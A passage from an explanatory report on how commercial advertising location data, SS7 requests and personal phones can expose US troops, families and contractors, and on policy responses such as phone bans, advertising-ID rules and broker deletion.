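The study counted requests to trackers but did not examine what data the trackers received, and it found no evidence that anyone sold it. Some requests may also have been blocked further along the network. A web tracker usually estimates location from an IP address, so this traffic would reveal much less about a soldier's movements than a phone does. Its main value to a broker may be in linking a person's devices. Master and colleagues noted that Criteo, a French advertising company in the sample, can track people across devices and could connect a government computer to its user's personal phone. That would identify the phone as belonging to someone who works for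 the Army.

The researchers acknowledged that their tool does not cover government smartphones, which connect through commercial carriers, or desktop programs that send data outside the browser. Preti and Harrell's *Privacy Under Pressure* also found gaps in browsers' own defences against commercial tracking.

In May 2026 Wyden and the other lawmakers asked the Pentagon what it had done about each of the six recommendations. They also wanted it to remove Google Chrome and similar browsers from its unclassified computers and phones. The Pentagon had not replied when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts* covered the letter in June.

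### Why is data from bases still on sale?

Wyden and Harrigan wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general on 4 September. They cited recent reports, which they did not name, that location data from military sites was still available. They offered three possible explanations: the services had not fully disabled the ID or had done so only recently, brokers could track phones without it, or the data came from personal phones.

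The first explanation is certainly true of the period before the summer. The Air Force finished changing its Android and Windows devices only on 27 July, so data on phones at an Air Force base in June could easily include issued ones. Even a perfect change in July would not remove those records from sale, so finding base data on sale in September doesn't show that the defences failed.

There is less evidence for the second. Edwards described how tracking without the ID could work, and the advertising auctions supply some of the necessary details, such as the IP address. But no public test shows a broker selling trails of American military phones tracked this way.

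Tracking that doesn't involve brokers is better documented. The Financial Times reported in July that someone had sent repeated location requests to phone networks in the Middle East shortly before the war and in its first days. The requests used SS7, an old system for exchanging information about roaming customers between phone networks. An operator with access can get a phone's approximate location, even if the owner has deleted the advertising ID and turned location services off. Gary Miller, a researcher at the watchdog Citizen Lab, linked at least some of the requests to an Iranian phone company. The networks blocked the requests in the data the newspaper saw, so that data doesn't show that anyone was found. SS7 requests can't explain the data that brokers offer for sale, but they do show that removing the ID would not hide troops from a state with access to a phone network.

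The third explanation is probably the most important. Personal phones carry the games, dating apps and weather apps that supply the data market, and PlanetRisk was using data from such apps when it noticed American soldiers in Syria. The phones that reporters followed from Ramstein to brothels were probably personal ones too. However, none of this measures how much each explanation matters, and the lawmakers' three explanations don't cover the phones on any base that belong to delivery drivers, visitors or local staff.

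The inspector general could use data that agencies already hold to test whether the phones were issued or personal. The Air Force changed its Android devices within five days, so the number of phones recorded at its bases should have dropped afterward if many were issued Android phones. If it barely changed, most of the phones probably belonged to individuals. The app names in the records would also help, because an issued phone is unlikely to have games such as Candy Crush.

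The inspector general's reply is still not public, and the Pentagon told Reuters that it would respond to the lawmakers directly. In October the inspector general published an audit of the military's main wireless contract, but that audit began with an earlier request from Wyden and Senator Schmitt. Slayton (2026, *Pentagon's wireless services left locations, data exposed, watchdog finds*) reported that weaknesses had left personnel open to tracking. The contract is worth $2.67 billion, and the armed forces had more than 568,000 wireless lines in January. The auditors found that the Pentagon had not checked whether phone companies were adequately protecting data that could reveal where troops were and whom they contacted (Latchem and Neal, 2026, *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies*). The audit covers data held by the carriers, so it does not answer the questions about advertising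 data.

### Banning or restricting personal phones

Galperin told Slayton that personal phones were a bigger risk than issued ones and that troops overseas "probably shouldn't be using them". The rules vary widely. *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (2026), a Reuters story published by Aaj TV, reports that many deployed troops must lock their phones away and that special operations forces can ban them on sensitive missions. In late July, two sources told Reuters that some troops in Jordan had been told they would have to give up their phones within days. A third said commanders in the region were considering the idea but had not decided. No later report appears to confirm that it happened.

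That plan was a response to the troops' videos more than to location data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had written to the troops on 28 July about a service member whose smart glasses filmed the run to a bunker during an Iranian attack. The video went on Instagram. Taking phones away would not have stopped that recording, but it would have cut off the location data.

A phone ban is hard on troops and their families. Many troops rely on their phones to tell relatives that they are safe, and Reuters reported that the prospect of confiscation had made some families anxious. By then the war had killed 18 American service members and wounded more than 600. Troops who badly want to call home may also hide a second phone.

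In May, the lawmakers proposed a milder step, an order to disable the advertising ID on every personal phone that Pentagon staff bring onto a base or take on deployment. This would cost almost nothing and let people keep their phones. But owners can turn the ID back on, and it would be hard to check thousands of phones that the military doesn't manage.

Even so, imperfect compliance would help, because brokers' files have many gaps. Suppose a unit has 40 people with one phone each, and a file covers one phone in 27, like the one the *New York Times* obtained. With no defences, there is a 78% chance that the file includes at least one of the unit's phones. If 95% of the unit obey the order, and that fully hides their phones, the chance falls to about 7%. On a base of 2,000 people, the same order reduces the expected number of phones in the file from 74 to about four. That is too few to show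 the base's daily timetable, though a foreign service could still follow those four home. The real figures would be worse if the people who ignore the order also have the most apps, or if the buyer has several files.

### Families and contractors

Military families live on or near bases, and commanders cannot order service members' children to delete an app. Clayton Swope of CSIS told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a data buyer could look for phones that spend the night in military housing. Family members' tablets and fitness trackers can also reveal a location. Swope advises families to refuse when an app asks to track them, which reduces the risk, but apps that need a location to work will still collect it.

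Contractors are a particular weakness in the Gulf and Iraq, where the United States moved some personnel into hotels to protect them. A US official told the Financial Times they believed actors linked to Iran had used commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. A person familiar with the matter said Iran was suspected of using advertising software to identify hotels there that housed American government staff and contractors. These are the most direct public statements linking Iran to advertising data, but they are beliefs and suspicions from anonymous sources.

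Missiles and drones hit several hotels in the region during the war, but another US official told the newspaper that any claim that data tracking played a significant role in attacks was "a departure from the facts". Iran also had simpler ways to find the hotels, since some personnel had written hotel reviews and Facebook posts. The Pentagon could require contractors to follow the same phone rules as troops, but those rules would not bind a hotel's staff or other guests.

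### Asking brokers to delete records

Deleting what brokers already hold would help with all of these groups. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2023), Fox, Master and colleagues recommended that the Army build or buy an opt-out service for troops, civilian staff and their families. They argued that the Army shouldn't rely too heavily on training people to protect themselves. In May, the lawmakers proposed a narrower step, in which the Pentagon would enrol its Californian residents in the state's new deletion platform.

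Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general now at Carnegie Mellon University, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there are about 3,000 brokers worldwide and more than 500 registered in California. By those figures, the platform reaches roughly one broker in six. Deletion would be more effective for named lists, like those the Duke team bought, than for location tables. A bulk request from the military could also do harm, because the request itself would be a list of military people. Having people sign up individually, through the same platform as other Californians, would avoid that.

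No part of the Pentagon has clear responsibility for the problem. Major Jessica Dawson of the Army Cyber Institute said in AFCEA's *On Point* that no entity in the department had a defence against commercial surveillance because of legitimate limits on its legal authority.

### When phones disappear

A successful restriction can reveal a unit's plans. Reporters counted up to 189 phones at Büchel. If 50 of those belonged to one unit and all disappeared from the data on the same day, a buyer with a live feed might see that about a quarter of the usual phones were missing and guess that the unit was about to move. No public source describes an adversary doing this, and a small unit's absence would be hard to notice in sparse records.

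Restrictions that apply all year give away less than ones that start just before an operation. Central Command's alert levels tighten location controls as the danger rises, so they give away more than constant restrictions would. A unit could leave its phones switched on at home when it deploys to keep the daily count of phones steady, but a closer look at the data would show that people had stopped carrying them on ordinary trips, such as to the supermarket.
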